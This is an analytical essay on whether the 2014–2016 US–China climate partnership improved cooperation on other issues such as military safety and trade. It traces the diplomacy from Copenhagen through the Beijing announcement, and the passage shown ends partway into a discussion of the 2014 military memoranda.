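# The US–China climate partnership of 2014–2016 and whether it improved cooperation on other issues

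## What the partnership was and what would count as spillover

The US–China climate partnership was a series of joint commitments that Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made between November 2014 and September 2016. It began in Beijing, where they jointly announced national climate targets, and peaked when both countries joined the Paris Agreement, the main global treaty on cutting emissions, on the same day. The two countries accounted for over a third of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* on the Beijing announcement. The Asia Society's *How U.S.-China Cooperation Spurred Global Momentum on Climate Change* notes that they had been at odds over climate for most of the previous two decades.

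By 2016 both governments were calling climate a pillar of their relationship. In the same years they quarrelled over cyber espionage, the South China Sea and trade. The question is whether working together on climate led them to cooperate on any of these other issues when they otherwise would not have. The same question now applies to their talks on artificial intelligence.

The main steps, and the American departures that followed, were these:

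- 12 November 2014: in Beijing, Obama and Xi announce what each country intends to do about its emissions after 2020.
- 25 September 2015: during Xi's state visit to Washington, they issue a second statement, largely about what the coming Paris conference should achieve.
- 12 December 2015: governments meeting in Paris adopt the Paris Agreement.
- 31 March 2016: in a third statement, the two presidents promise to sign the agreement on 22 April and to join it as early as possible that year.
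- 3 September 2016: both countries deposit their formal papers of membership with the UN Secretary-General, an event that the White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) marks as a step towards the agreement's early entry into force.
- Late 2020: the United States leaves the agreement near the end of Donald Trump's first term. It remains the only country to have left, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*.
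- 19 February 2021: the United States returns under Joe Biden, on the date that the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program gives.
- 27 January 2026: the second US exit takes effect, a year after Washington gave the notice printed in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025).
- 27 February 2026: Washington gives notice that it will also leave the older treaty on which the Paris Agreement rests. That exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, under the terms in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

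### The basic terms of climate diplomacy

Members of the older treaty, the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, aim to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate. Resources, an environmental policy magazine, calls the treaty the foundation for later agreements. The members meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP), and the 2015 meeting in Paris was the twenty-first, or COP21.

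Under the Paris Agreement, governments try to keep warming well below 2°C, and if possible to 1.5°C. Each sets its own targets in a plan called a nationally determined contribution, which it is supposed to make more ambitious every five years. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes these plans as the backbone of the agreement. Members also assess the combined effect of their plans every five years. The freedom to choose targets matters for any argument about trust, because a government that can usually pick something it was willing to do anyway risks little by relying on its partner.

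Washington and Beijing had long disagreed about how much each should do on climate. The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities holds that all countries must act but that rich countries bear more responsibility. Chinese negotiators have long cited it to argue that the burden falls on developed economies, above all the United States, while American presidents of both parties have answered that no global deal means much unless China does more. The magazine The Wire China reports that the two countries have never agreed on how to share the burden. In November 2014 they agreed on wording that added the phrase "in light of different national circumstances" to the principle, according to the text printed in *China, US promise to reduce emissions* (Lan, 2014).

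### Spillover, linkage and separation

Spillover happens when cooperation on one issue causes cooperation on another that would otherwise have happened later or not at all. Suppose two governments sign a climate deal in November and an agreement on military hotlines in December. The hotline agreement counts as spillover only if, without the climate deal, they would have signed it later or never.

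The idea of spillover goes back to the political scientist Ernst Haas, who argued in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) that West European states that had pooled their coal and steel would have to integrate neighbouring sectors, such as transport, to make the first arrangement work. Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, distinguish this technical pressure from a political one, in which national elites, including officials, get used to working together and begin to look for joint solutions by habit.

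Only political spillover has much chance of applying to the United States and China. Steelworks need railways, but a carbon target doesn't require a settlement over reefs in the South China Sea. European officials also had a permanent Commission that brokered compromises among them and had its own reasons for wanting more integration, while American and Chinese officials had no such body. *The uniting of Europe and the foundation of EU studies* (Rosamond, 2005) explains that Haas expected integration mainly among pluralist societies. By the mid-1970s Haas had called his theory obsolete, though Rosamond thinks later readers made too much of that. The European case supplies the term and one plausible mechanism, but little reason to expect that mechanism to work between two rivals.

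Linkage means setting concessions or conduct on one issue as a condition for progress on another. Separation, which scholars also call compartmentalisation, means keeping one issue apart so that disputes over other issues do not harm progress on it. The Liberal Patriot, an American politics magazine, described Biden's version of separation as "reverse or anti-linkage".

The two policies came into open conflict in September 2021. John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, wanted to treat climate as a "critical standalone issue" (Axios 2021). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, replied that Washington wanted climate to be an oasis in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too. China Daily (2021) carried the official Chinese account. Wang may have been predicting that climate talks cannot flourish when everything else goes badly, or he may have been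 demanding concessions in return for climate cooperation, which is linkage. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, leaned towards the second reading and saw Chinese policymakers as reluctant to give Washington climate successes without concessions elsewhere. A columnist in The Japan Times (2021) thought the threat made no sense, since China needs a stable climate as much as anyone, and compared it to a man holding off a crowd by pointing a gun at his own head.

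### Trusting a partner and sharing an interest with it

The columnist's point depends on the difference between trust and shared interest, which discussions of the partnership often blur. A government trusts another when it relies on the other's promise even though the other might gain by breaking it. When they share an interest, the other government would benefit from doing what it promised anyway, so the promise matters little.

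The climate partnership may have needed only the shared interest. Obama and Xi both regarded climate as urgent and important, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth, and both wanted a deal in Paris. Trust seems to have been scarcer. The Wire China reports that neither side trusts the other to honour its commitments. In September 2015 the two presidents asked for a system of reporting and review "to build mutual trust and confidence", a phrase in the text that appears in the USC US-China Institute's *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015). That wording fits a relationship in which trust was still something to be built. (It was also a demand about the Paris rules for every country, so one should not read too much into it.)

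If the partnership came only from a shared interest in limiting warming, there is no particular reason to expect spillover, because that interest gives neither navy a reason to operate differently. Trust could in principle extend to other issues, but it may also stay with the people who acquired it. An American climate negotiator can come to rely on his Chinese counterpart while Pentagon officials who have never dealt with that counterpart act as they did before. For trust to carry over, someone with authority over the other issue has to come to trust the other side more.

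### Five explanations

The hope for trust carry-over, in which success on one issue makes each side readier to rely on the other elsewhere, predates the partnership. In 2009 the Asia Society and Pew Center on Global Climate Change published a "roadmap" for US–China work on energy and climate, and one of the project's two stated goals was to make relations between the countries more stable. Garrett and Adams, in *Road to rapprochement*, introduced it as an opening for "a global strategic transformation". A working group convened by the Carnegie Council and a Chinese think tank, the China Reform Forum, said that cooperation both requires trust and produces it. When Kerry visited China in July 2023, after some hard years, the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) still saw climate as a tentative path to rebuilding trust. These are expectations about what cooperation could do, so they don't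 show that it built trust.

A common cause would give the climate partnership less credit. Several agreements may arrive together because something else produced them all, most obviously a summit that both leaders want to succeed, which gives every ministry a deadline and both leaders a reason to add to the list of achievements. On 31 March 2016 Obama and Xi issued joint statements on climate and nuclear security, and Xi spoke in the same remarks of trade, military ties, counterterrorism and cybersecurity (*Joint Statement by President Obama and President Xi Jinping of China*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 2016). An observer who saw only the results might conclude that climate cooperation had led to the other agreements, when the summit deadline had produced them all.

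The policy of keeping the climate talks separate from other disputes can also explain the record. On this view, the talks went well because both sides kept those disputes out of them, but they did nothing to ease the disputes because the same separation tended to keep goodwill from spreading.

Under dependence, climate cooperation rises and falls with the overall relationship but does not shape it. Tu (2022), in *Sino-American Climate Diplomacy*, saw only a slim chance that the attempt to isolate climate from the two countries' other disagreements would succeed, and thought that Washington and Beijing would have to improve their general relationship before they could work closely on climate.

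The last explanation is that Washington went softer on other issues to protect the climate talks. The Lowy Institute describes the general mechanism, in which governments that know how much Washington wants climate progress can use that as leverage for other things. This explanation is hard to distinguish from trust carrying over to other issues, because in both cases American conduct becomes milder after climate progress. To tell them apart, one has to ask whether China's conduct changed too, and whether American officials held back because they believed Chinese assurances or because they feared losing the climate deal.

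Each explanation leads one to expect a different record:

| Explanation | Order of events | Reasons officials gave | Elsewhere, when climate talks stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust carry-over | Climate success comes first, new cooperation later | Experience on climate made them readier to rely on the other side | Cooperation weakens, perhaps after a delay |
| Common cause | Agreements bunch around summits, in no fixed order | The summit, its deadline, the leaders' wish for results | Little changes unless the common cause has gone too |
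| Separation | Climate deals and disputes run side by side | Climate stands alone | Little changes |
| Dependence | The wider relationship moves first, climate follows | Climate cannot do well in a bad relationship | Relations had already soured; the stop adds little |
| Cost | US restraint comes just before climate milestones | They held back to protect the climate deal | Washington takes a harder line |

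Several of these can be true together. A general improvement in relations might have made a climate deal possible (dependence), a summit might then have bundled it with other agreements (common cause), and one of those agreements might still have come a little sooner because the negotiators had learned to rely on each other. Separation might have held in 2015 but not in 2022. But climate cooperation cannot have been separate from a given dispute and eased it at the same time, so each issue has to be assessed individually.

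### Testing the explanations on a single case

There was only one US–China climate partnership, and nobody can rerun 2014 without it. But a single case still allows some comparisons.

The years before 2014 provide a baseline. If Washington and Beijing reached military or economic agreements at about the same rate while they were still at odds over climate, climate success was hardly necessary for such agreements. A rise after 2014 would be expected if trust carried over from climate to other issues, but other things also changed in those years, including China's leadership. The starting date is also somewhat arbitrary. The White House traced the partnership to a 2013 meeting between Obama and Xi at Sunnylands, California, so an agreement made before November 2014 might still owe something to earlier climate work.

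Tracing each agreement back to its causes can reveal more. This means establishing when talks on it began, who wanted it, what threat or reward moved each side, and whether anyone who made the decision had climate in mind. If the two sides settled the terms before any climate success, climate can have had little to do with them. If a hesitant official agreed because of what he had seen in the climate talks, that would be strong evidence that trust had carried over.

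Public statements are weaker evidence here than private ones. Xi closed his remarks in March 2016 by promising to "build mutual trust", but a leader would say that at a summit whichever of the five explanations was true, so the promise does little to help us choose between them. An American official's admission that the government delayed some measure to protect the climate deal would be much stronger evidence, because officials rarely volunteer such things.

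If climate cooperation was supporting cooperation on other issues, ending it should have done some damage there. The best test would be a break caused by something outside the relationship. Trump's withdrawals from the Paris Agreement come fairly close, since they owed more to American politics than to any quarrel with Beijing, but he also changed American policy on trade with China, which makes any damage hard to attribute. In August 2022, Beijing suspended the climate talks, along with military and other channels, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. That is good evidence that a dispute could stop climate cooperation, but so much else stopped at once that it is hard to isolate the effect of losing climate cooperation.

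The same difficulty arises when climate cooperation restarts. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to put their stalled climate working group into operation, as Biden and Xi were meeting near San Francisco. In CSIS's *What the Sunnylands Statement Means for U.S.-China Climate Cooperation*, Deborah Seligsohn and Ilaria Mazzocco suggested that a climate agreement with concrete areas for action might signal a wider willingness to stabilise relations. If they were right, the agreement reflected improving relations, and separate evidence would be needed to show that it also helped improve them.

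## From Copenhagen to the Beijing announcement, 2009–2014

When Obama took office in January 2009, the climate dispute between the United States and China centred on the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set national limits on emissions. The limits applied only to developed countries. Todd Stern, Obama's climate envoy, calls this division a "firewall" in a Georgetown University podcast interview, *Todd Stern* (2019), and recalls that it helped make the treaty "dead on arrival" in the United States.

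Some people tried to get round the problem in private. Taipei Times (2009) reported that senior Republicans and Democrats, including Obama's future science adviser John Holdren, had held secret talks in China during the last months of the Bush administration. By March 2009 the talks had produced a draft agreement on joint climate action, but the two governments did not sign it.

In the same month Stern first met his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua. Xie was vice chairman of the National Development and Reform Commission, the agency that writes China's five-year plans. Stern told him that the two countries quarrelled about so much else that climate could become a "positive pillar" of the relationship. Yu says in *Climate of Trust*, a Chinese podcast episode on the history of the cooperation, that the governments signed a memorandum that July calling energy and climate a pillar. Officials were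 using the word five years before the Beijing announcement, when they had little success to point to, so its return in 2015 and 2016 is weak evidence that climate cooperation had changed the relationship.

### The Copenhagen conference

Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on a successor to Kyoto. The United States had pledged to bring its emissions 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. China had pledged to cut its carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide it emits per unit of economic output, by 40–45% over the same period. (Under an intensity target, total emissions can still rise if the economy grows fast enough.)

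The two countries disagreed less about these numbers than about whether they should be legally binding. China would not accept a binding target, and the United States would not accept one unless China did, so the Danish hosts began to aim for political commitments instead. Then someone leaked a Danish draft, and developing countries that had expected to write the text themselves were furious. By the second-to-last evening, it looked as if there would be no agreement.

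On the final day, Obama's staff had trouble finding the Chinese delegation. They heard that the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, was meeting elsewhere in the building with the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa, and Obama walked in unannounced. By Stern's account, China gave way on two points in about an hour. Developing countries would submit their pledges to the UN climate body, and their reports on their own emissions would go through "international consultations and analysis". The full conference still refused to adopt the resulting Copenhagen Accord and only took note of it.

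In the Guardian, the British writer Mark Lynas, who was in the room, accused China of wrecking the Copenhagen talks and deliberately humiliating Obama. Physics Today's *How and why did China wreck the COP15 climate deal?* (2009) excerpts his article. Carbon Brief's *A detailed look at the US and China's historic climate deal* blames obstruction by both countries. One of the last things China conceded was outside review of its emissions reports, which is what a government would most want from a partner it did not trust.

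### The Clean Energy Research Center

In November 2009, a month before Copenhagen, Obama and China's then president, Hu Jintao, announced a joint research programme, the US–China Clean Energy Research Center (CERC). It was one of several clean energy agreements the two countries signed that month. They had cooperated on energy research since a 1979 science agreement. Any trust this had built between scientists did not extend to the climate diplomats, who clashed in Copenhagen despite working on a closely related subject. The joint research continued after the clash.

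CERC had three consortia, for advanced coal technology, energy-efficient buildings and clean vehicles. The two countries funded them equally, and the total budget was $150 million over five years, half of it from companies and other partners, according to the U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center's *2013–2014 Annual Report*. If the governments split their half evenly, each paid about $7.5 million a year, a small sum for governments of their size. *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal spending, put all American obligations for clean energy cooperation with China at about $97 million for the fiscal years 2008–2015, or some $12 million a year, which is also small for a government of that size.

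The programme employed or supported about 1,100 researchers on 88 projects by April 2014, when the Georgetown University scholar Joanna Lewis described it to a congressional commission. Lewis (2014), in *Hearing on U.S.-China Clean Energy Cooperation*, explained that its most unusual feature was a contract on intellectual property that every participant had to accept. American and Chinese lawyers had spent months negotiating it. Researchers from the two countries jointly owned anything they invented together, but if researchers from only one country made an invention, they had to negotiate in good faith over a licence for the other side. Participants who could not settle a dispute could take it to an arbitration panel under United Nations rules, so neither side had to rely on the other's courts.

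An arrangement like this lets people work together when they don't trust each other much, and its effect on trust seems to have been modest. Lewis wrote only that CERC "may ultimately play an important role" in building trust among participants. Lewis also found that many participants had joined because they thought the contract might help their work in China, although they did not expect it to solve all their problems. American companies valued the government backing, which gave them leverage in getting demonstration projects approved, and many put in far more of their own money than the governments contributed. All three consortia had reported inventions by mid-2013.

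GAO's auditors later heard of no significant problems with how the US Energy Department managed the risks to intellectual property. But the Daily Caller News Foundation's *DOE-Backed ‘Clean Energy’ Projects Hampered By Fears China Will Steal Tech* quotes GAO's finding that companies were reluctant to bring in "background" property, which they had owned before joining. The companies were willing to share what the contract covered but guarded the rest.

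The buildings consortium made stronger claims. Its summary of benefits (CERC-BEE, 2021) listed trust with foreign governments and a basis for wider cooperation among the gains from joint research, but a programme that depends on public money has a reason to claim such benefits. Yu also writes that the early cooperation "fostered mutual trust", but does not name an official whose views it changed. In a 2024 interview with Wang in *How to Cooperate with China on Climate*, Lewis called CERC the most ambitious thing any country had done with China on climate and energy. She attributed its success to joint funding and to researchers from both sides choosing the projects together, which gave each country a stake in the results, an explanation closer to shared interest than to trust.

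In 2014 the two governments renewed CERC for a second phase, from 2016 to 2020. It later added consortia on trucks and on the links between water and energy, according to the World Resources Institute's *U.S.-China Clean Energy Collaboration*. Lewis told China Daily that the two countries signed no new agreement for several years during Trump's first term. The buildings consortium was still advertising its benefits in July 2021, but by 2024 Lewis spoke of CERC in the past tense. CERC appears to have lapsed when its mandate ran out.

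### The climate steps of 2013

Official climate diplomacy picked up when John Kerry became secretary of state in early 2013. That April he and the Chinese state councillor Yang Jiechi set up a Climate Change Working Group. Its first five projects covered heavy vehicles, smart electricity grids, carbon capture, emissions data, and energy efficiency in buildings and industry. The group reported each summer to the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the two countries' yearly cabinet-level meeting. Stern found that deadline useful because officials needed something new to announce each time.

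In the project on emissions data, China was willing to work with Americans on how to collect and manage the data, three and a half years after it resisted outside review of its reports at Copenhagen. Lewis listed the measurement of emissions among the sensitive topics on which American officials had long been unable to reach agreements with China. The change could reflect growing trust, though helping a country improve its statistics is much less intrusive than auditing them.

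In June 2013 Obama and Xi first met as presidents, at Sunnylands in California, and agreed to work together to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Manufacturers had adopted HFCs for air conditioners and refrigerators because they do not damage the ozone layer, but these gases trap a great deal of heat. Stern and Xie had begun negotiating the agreement in Beijing and finished it by telephone over a couple of weeks. They proposed to control the gases through the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Under that treaty developing countries take on much the same duties as rich ones, but about ten years later, so China could agree to act on HFCs without giving up its position in the main climate talks.

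Stern remembers the HFC agreement as the most important concrete result of the Sunnylands meeting. According to The Irrawaddy (2014), senior officials told reporters in November 2014 that the White House had taken the agreement as a sign that China might be open to a broader climate deal. By their account, one success had made them readier to try for another, which is what trust carry-over would look like, but both were climate issues handled by the same negotiators.

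The UN talks also made a joint announcement easier. In Warsaw in November 2013, governments agreed to call what each country would bring to Paris a "contribution" instead of a "commitment". With the new wording, China could name a target without accepting the kind of obligation it had refused in Copenhagen. Forest Trends' *How The Warsaw Climate Talks Spawned The New China-US Climate Deal* (2014) argues that this change was the real turning point and that the Beijing announcement followed from it. That probably claims too much, since the change did not oblige countries to make a joint announcement.

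### The secret talks of 2014

In January 2014 Kerry called Stern to his office and asked what they should do next. Someone on Stern's team suggested that the two presidents announce their countries' targets for Paris together in November, when Obama would be in Beijing for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Stern liked the idea but doubted that China would want to "walk down the aisle" with the United States, given its ties to other developing countries.

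*How a deal was sealed*, by the American journalist Goodell, gives the fullest account of what followed. Goodell travelled with the American delegation that summer and interviewed Stern and John Podesta, the White House counsellor who led on climate.

In February, Stern telephoned Xie from Seoul and argued that an ambitious deal could build momentum for Paris. Xie was interested. Kerry then raised the idea with Xi and other leaders in Beijing, who also found it interesting but, in Podesta's words, "were not eager to pursue it".

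In March 2014, Obama wrote privately to Xi to press for a climate agreement. The letter also discussed North Korea's nuclear programme and the territorial disputes in the South China Sea. Officials cited by The Irrawaddy described it as a list of possible common ground that included military cooperation and trade. When the two presidents met in The Hague late that month, Xi was noncommittal on climate.

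The March letter matters to the question of spillover because Obama was already proposing cooperation on military matters and trade before Xi had agreed to anything on climate for 2014. If agreements on those subjects came later, the American wish for them did not come from the success of the climate announcement. No account of the letter mentions a condition tying progress on one subject to progress on another, so it was not linkage either.

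In June the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed its Clean Power Plan to cut power plant emissions to 30% below their 2005 level by 2030. This gave American negotiators a policy to cite in addition to a promise. In July Kerry, Podesta and Stern went to Beijing for the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. Podesta, Stern and the energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, spent a full day with their counterparts going over the likely costs of different cuts. The Chinese side said a deal might be possible, "but not until 2015". When Stern walked with Goodell on the last day, he did not know whether China would offer a cap on carbon, a cap on coal or a quota for renewable energy.

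In September 2014, Obama sent Xi a second letter, two pages long, about what they could deliver in November, mainly the climate announcement. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, visited Beijing and heard that China wanted to go ahead. Xi then skipped the UN climate summit in New York, which outsiders took as a bad sign. But he sent Vice Premier Zhang Gaoli, who asked to see Obama and told him that Xi had decided to make the deal and wanted to announce it in Beijing around the time of APEC.

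A few days after the announcement, Xie described the same meeting differently in an interview with Hu in *Clearing the Air With a Sino-U.S. Climate Pact*. He said Zhang brought two messages from Xi: an invitation to visit China for APEC, and a call to strengthen climate cooperation and set goals for the years after 2020. Xie did not mention Obama's letters. An American reader of Goodell would think Xi had accepted Obama's proposal, while a Chinese reader of Xie might think the reverse.

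In late October, Podesta and Stern returned to Beijing, where the Chinese finally told them that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak by 2030. The Americans wanted an earlier date, but learned that the Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Communist Party, had already approved 2030. The American target was to cut emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025.

Podesta and Stern were unsure whether a 2030 peak in China's emissions was enough for two presidents to announce. The Chinese had mentioned an internal goal of getting 20% of their energy from sources other than fossil fuels by 2030, and the Americans pressed them to make it public. China wanted language on the different duties of developed and developing countries that the Americans could not accept. Podesta and Stern left Beijing for the second time that year without a deal. Politico's *The climate deal that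 almost wasn't* (2014) reported that it was unclear until shortly before Obama's departure whether there would be a joint announcement.

They settled the text by email and telephone. China agreed to publish the 20% goal and to say that it would try to peak earlier. It also agreed to describe the targets as part of a longer move towards low-carbon economies, which Podesta said was very important to Obama. In return, the text kept the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, with the added phrase about national circumstances. Goodell writes that the last details were settled the day before the summit, while Xie says that the text became final on the day of the announcement. Obama and Xi discussed it privately over dinner on 11 November and made it public the next day.

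Xie later said that each country had set its target independently and that the targets were not negotiable, according to Boullenois in *Anticipating COP 21, The US-China announcement on climate change*. Podesta's account partly supports him. The Americans asked for an earlier peak but did not get one. They got a public version of a goal China had already set, along with some helpful wording. But each side could have refused to appear with the other, and Stern says both understood this from the beginning. The negotiation was mostly about whether each president would endorse what the other had already decided to offer.

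### What the two countries promised

In the final text, the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), each government "intends" to meet its targets. Both would make best efforts to go further, the United States by cutting emissions 28%, the upper end of its range, and China by peaking its emissions before 2030. Neither would face a penalty for missing its targets.

The White House claimed that the American target would double the pace of cuts. This can be checked by setting 2005 emissions at 100. A 17% cut leaves 83 in 2020, and cuts of 26% and 28% leave 74 and 72 in 2025. Going from 83 to 74 in five years requires a cut of about 2.3% a year, since 83 × (1 − 0.023)⁵ ≈ 74.

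| Period | Emissions (2005 = 100) | Points cut each year | Cut as a share of the previous year's emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2020 | 100 to 83 | 1.1 | 1.2% |
| 2020–2025, 26% target | 83 to 74 | 1.8 | 2.3% |
| 2020–2025, 28% target | 83 to 72 | 2.2 | 2.8% |

The last column matches the White House figures. Calling this a doubling slightly overstates the change, because each year's cut is a percentage of a smaller total. The pace rises by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9 when measured in percentage points of 2005 emissions.

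Stern also said that a 28% cut put the country on a straight line to an 80% reduction by 2050. This is correct if the line starts at the 2020 goal and both cuts are measured from 2005. Emissions would have to fall from 83% of the 2005 level in 2020 to 20% in 2050, or 2.1 percentage points a year, which would leave them 27.5% below the 2005 level in 2025.

The political scientist Busby (2014) noted that American emissions were already about 10% below their 2005 level, but that they had risen again the year before and existing policies would not reach the new target. Congress was not going to help, so Obama would have to rely on regulations that a court or a later president could undo.

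China's main target is harder to evaluate because it set a date for the peak in emissions but not a level. Busby cites Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations, who asked whether emissions would peak 10%, 15% or 25% above their level at the time. Some analysts thought China's emissions would peak around 2030 anyway. Xie said Chinese think tanks had produced estimates from 2025 to 2035, with 2040 as the worst case if the government took no special measures. The target of "around 2030" was in the middle of the 2025–2035 range. The White House expected the peak to come sooner than the target date.

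The non-fossil share may have been the more demanding promise. China was already aiming for 11.4% in 2015, so the share had to rise by a factor of about 1.75 in fifteen years. China's total energy use was also growing. If it grew by a third over the period, for example, supply from nuclear, hydro, wind, solar and other clean sources would have to grow by a factor of about 2.3. The White House estimated that China would need another 800–1,000 gigawatts of such capacity by 2030, close to the total generating capacity of the United States. Over sixteen years, that is 50 to 63 gigawatts a year, or roughly the capacity of one large nuclear reactor every week.

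### The charge that the deal was one-sided

Mitch McConnell, the incoming Senate majority leader, called the agreement an "unrealistic plan", as the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014) reported. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called it the most one-sided deal since the sale of Manhattan for $24. They objected that the United States had promised expensive cuts within a decade, while China could keep increasing its emissions for sixteen years. Physics Today's *Critics denounce China climate pact as “lopsided,” “suicidal,” and a “charade”* (2014) collected more such objections.

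Podesta and Stern had expected this, so they had pressed China to publish its 20% goal. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, used that goal to answer Krauthammer. He told Goodell that China could not wait until New Year's Eve in 2029 and then "suddenly build 1,000 gigawatts of clean energy in one night". Defenders of China also pointed out that its emissions per person were far below America's and that rich countries had caused most of the warming so far.

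Whitehouse is right that the target required China to start building early, but that doesn't show China would have built less without the deal. The 20% goal already existed inside the Chinese government, so China may well have built the same amount anyway. The same is partly true of the United States, where the Clean Power Plan came before the agreement. Critics who said that Washington gave up a lot for little in return were therefore partly right. China probably gave up little that it wanted to keep, but it is not clear that the United States gave up much either, since Obama already wanted to make these cuts.

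Goodell thought China's promise might be more credible than America's, because the party leadership had approved it and would write it into law. David Victor, a professor of international relations, told him it was unclear whether this was "an Obama climate agreement or a US climate agreement". Chinese experts at a government climate research centre shared this doubt and expected opposition in Congress to make the American target hard to meet. They still welcomed the deal, so their support can't have depended on much confidence that the United States would meet its target.

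### Why each side wanted it

Air pollution gave China a strong reason to burn less coal. One study that Goodell cites linked the pollution to 1.2 million premature deaths in China in 2010, and Max Baucus, the American ambassador, expected a "social revolt" if the government did not deal with it. Xie agreed that smog had made people more aware of the environment and had led the government to promise more. He also hoped the targets would force reforms on an economy that, in his view, relied too heavily on natural resources. These reasons explain why China would set targets, but not why Xi would announce them beside an American president, since a target announced alone would have cleaned the air just as well.

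The Paris conference better explains the announcement. Stern and Podesta believed that developing countries would follow China, and that an early announcement would give Washington more influence over the outcome. The experts at the research centre regarded American acceptance of differentiated responsibilities as a huge gain for China, and they thought the wording mattered more than the numbers because it would shape the global agreement.

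The APEC summit in Beijing probably did not create the climate deal, but it seems to have brought it forward by some months. In July 2014 Chinese officials had said that a deal would have to wait until 2015, but by late September Xi wanted it in time for the summit. Pollution had not changed much in those two months, and an announcement in early 2015 would still have come well before the Paris conference. But the summit was closer, and Obama had written a letter about what the two presidents could deliver there. Xi was the host, and the Los Angeles Times' *Obama, Chinese president try to show cooperation amid tensions* (2014) described both men trying to play down months of strain over cyber espionage, political protests and territorial disputes. Inside Energy & Environment's *The Road to Paris 2015* (2014) suggests that the announcement mattered inside China mainly because it showed the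 country's standing with the United States. Obama had his own reasons to want a success abroad, as his party had just lost the midterm elections. A summit deadline could also bring forward agreements on other subjects, and the two presidents announced several others that week.

The last motive was to improve the relationship itself. A longer version of Goodell's article, Rolling Stone's *The Secret Deal to Save the Planet*, reports that Stern's colleagues at the State Department sensed in early 2014 that the Chinese were looking for common ground to help improve relations. Harvard's Program on Negotiation's *Getting past “You go first”* likewise lists climate as a fairly uncontroversial subject on which the two countries could improve relations. This American impression of Chinese thinking should not carry much weight alone, but it fits what some Chinese writers said in public. Tang Xinhua,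 an international relations researcher, wrote in June 2015 that the two countries found it hard to cooperate on security and that climate could open up further areas for cooperation.

If the impression was right, it complicates the idea that climate cooperation simply depends on the wider relationship. Relations were getting worse in 2014, which should have made the climate talks harder, but the strain may instead have been one reason Beijing agreed. However, a government that chose climate as the place to start improving relations would probably make other friendly gestures at the same time, and those would result from its wish for better relations, not from the climate deal.

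### Distrust between governments and trust between negotiators

People who watched the talks closely did not think the two countries trusted each other. Li Shuo, a Greenpeace activist in Beijing, told Goodell it was very hard for either side to believe what the other was saying. Orville Schell, who headed the Asia Society's centre on US–China relations, saw no warmth between Obama and Xi. He described "a lack of trust, a paranoid attitude toward each other", but said they also knew they had to work together.

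Stern's memories of Xie are quite different. He says they became very good friends, although Xie spoke almost no English and they talked through an interpreter. Each took the other to his home town. Stern took Xie to a Chicago Cubs baseball game and had him to dinner at his house in Washington. Goodell reports that Stern thought of Xie as a "straight shooter" who, like himself, wanted progress on the climate.

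These accounts can all be true, because Stern and Xie relied on each other for something fairly specific, which was to learn which refusals were final and which were bargaining positions. Stern describes asking repeatedly until he was sure he had reached "bedrock", and says they then looked for a solution within those limits. When the Chinese said in October that 2030 could not move, it helped to have a good idea of whether that was true. Podesta made a similar point in 2024, after becoming climate envoy himself. He told MyRGV that personal relationships "only go so far", but that they help each side believe the other is being honest about what is possible.

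The two sides also kept the talks secret for nine months, even though many people knew about them. A leak would have embarrassed both presidents, so each side needed some confidence in the other's discretion, but each government also had its own reasons to stay quiet.

Stern trusted Xie to be honest about his limits, which is different from trusting the Chinese government to keep a promise it would rather not keep. That trust was also personal, built over five years of dinners and arguments. Stern lists the South China Sea, human rights, currency and intellectual property among the conflicts that lasted through the whole administration, and he and Xie negotiated none of them.

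## Other US–China agreements of 2014–2016 and what produced them

The Beijing summit where Obama and Xi announced their climate targets also produced agreements on military safety, visas and technology tariffs. The two presidents also promised to cooperate on Ebola, Iran, North Korea and an investment treaty. Over the next two years, both countries joined the Iran nuclear agreement and voted for tougher UN sanctions on North Korea. This record is the best evidence for the view that climate cooperation spread to other issues.

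The order of events fits that belief. In late September 2014 Obama received Xi's message that he wanted a climate deal. By 12 November China had also stopped blocking an expansion of tariff-free trade in technology and had signed military safety measures that, according to a Brookings commentary, it had refused for almost two decades. Beijing Review (2014), a Chinese state magazine, wrote of a "surprisingly long list of deals". Pei (2014), in *What the U.S. and China understand, that Putin fails to see*, expected the four main agreements to help stabilise the relationship, and the Carnegie Endowment (2014) thought the summit's achievements could be "self-reinforcing". The Communist Party's main newspaper forecast that as "mutual trust" grew, common interests would expand and differences would shrink.

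Defenders of the idea that the climate partnership improved cooperation on other issues can also point to later events. In September 2015 the two presidents called climate "a new pillar in their bilateral relationship" in a statement reproduced by the USC US-China Institute. That same month, their militaries finished rules for encounters between aircraft. In the podcast episode *Cooler Relations (I)*, Stern recalls that Xi opened his meeting with Obama in Paris that November by calling climate a "bright spot" in the relationship.

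This case treats the agreements as a package. Whether climate cooperation helped produce the others depends on how each agreement came about.

### The military memoranda

In the first of the two voluntary military memoranda, each side agreed to notify the other of major military activities, including new defence policies, and to let the other observe some exercises. The second memorandum set rules of behaviour for encounters at sea. Its title also refers to aircraft, but it covered only ships at first, as Lawrence, Leggett and Morrison explained to Congress in *President Obama's November 2014 Visit to China* (2014).

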